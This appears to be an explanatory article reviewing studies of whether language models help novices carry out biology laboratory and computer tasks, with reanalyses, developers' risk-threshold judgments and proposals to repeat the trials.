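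Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, it would have needed about 250 people in each group.

Before the trial, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. They clearly overestimated how many would succeed, and the 15-point rise they predicted is well outside the trial's confidence interval for the difference. However, their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial doesn't rule out, because its interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

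Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that the benefit was probably modest.

Modest benefits can compound when a project requires every step to work. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent tasks by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. In the same analysis, the estimated multiplier for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3, probably because the AI group did no better at assembling DNA.

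### Whether participants got better at using the models

Hong and colleagues did not report how skilfully people used the models each week, so the trial can't show directly whether they got better at using them. Between weeks 2 and 8, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating and demanding, so the researchers attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than the tasks' difficulty.

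Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone work conveys hand skills better than text does. Participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Images might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a considerable benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which could have masked a benefit.

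The AI group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, so even a clear improvement late in the trial would have been hard to attribute to practice.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

Novices benefited much more from AI in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked only one way.

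Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices became more capable than virologists.

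As in the medical trial, the AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants had much less need for a model because they had the paper.

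Differences in tasks and participants could explain why the two studies got different results. On a computer-based test, a user can get full credit by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, where one mistake can undo days of work, the user also has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Some of Zhang's participants also had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at getting answers than the laboratory novices.

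### Did the tests overstate the danger?

One reading of the laboratory trial is that static scores overstated the danger of the 2025 models, because novices couldn't use the models' knowledge. METR's article, by a co-author of the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat because of the result.

But the models could not always produce the right answer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the research organisations SecureBio and RAND examined participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a part of the DNA task that people could plan entirely on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used a workable plan in their final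 attempt.

Twelve people completed the DNA task, or 41% of those with a workable plan, compared with 21% on the original count. Poor manual skill therefore explained fewer of the failures than it had seemed to, and bad advice explained more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions much better.

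This supports the other reading, that the trial's result will soon be out of date. In the AI group, 60 people got far enough to request materials. If a newer model had given all of them a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. Four of the original 12 completed all three core tasks, and at the same rate about eight of the 25 would have. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan with a weaker model may have been more capable than the rest. Even if it were right, a trial of this size couldn't reliably distinguish eight successes from the internet group's five.

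There is less evidence that practice would close the gap. METR argues that people may need time to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. But individual Copilot users barely changed their requests over months. Users in a later trial might be more skilful mainly because they had grown up with better chatbots.

Both readings could be right, since the tests could have overstated the danger in 2025 and still give a fair estimate of the danger from a later model. Novices are also only one source of risk. METR notes that the trial addressed a single threat and that trials of AI help for expert teams would be much harder to run.

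### How developers treat the risk now

Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 news article, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. The laboratory trial can't settle that question because its participants, though similarly educated, used models from a year earlier, and because its confidence interval includes a substantial benefit.

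The novice trial has little bearing on the higher threshold, which concerns expert knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach this threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic still thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold either, and it kept the biological safeguards on the public version.

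MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September decision and objects that it depends heavily on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Small evaluations can miss a real effect, just as the novice trial could. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

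Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If legitimate researchers can get approval, this arrangement reduces the harm from overestimating the danger.

Developers have also broadened their tests. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026 included two trials of how much the model helped people, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to the problems that novices brought to the models in the laboratory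 trial, but the test still measures an AI agent working alone.

### Repeating the trial

No repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether developers' interpretation of benchmark scores is still correct. Between trials, developers would continue to run the benchmarks on every new model.

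The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the money. It also points out that a company can act on a late result only if it can still tighten the model's safeguards, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the 2025 trial's result, but they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the result may not fully explain the change.

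A repeat could test both explanations for the 2025 result by randomly assigning novices to a mid-2025 model or a current one, and giving half of each group several weeks of practice first. Comparing the models would show how much the advice had improved, and comparing the practised and unpractised groups would show how much users can learn. With success rates near 6%, researchers would need either to recruit many more participants or to use progress through the steps as the main measure.
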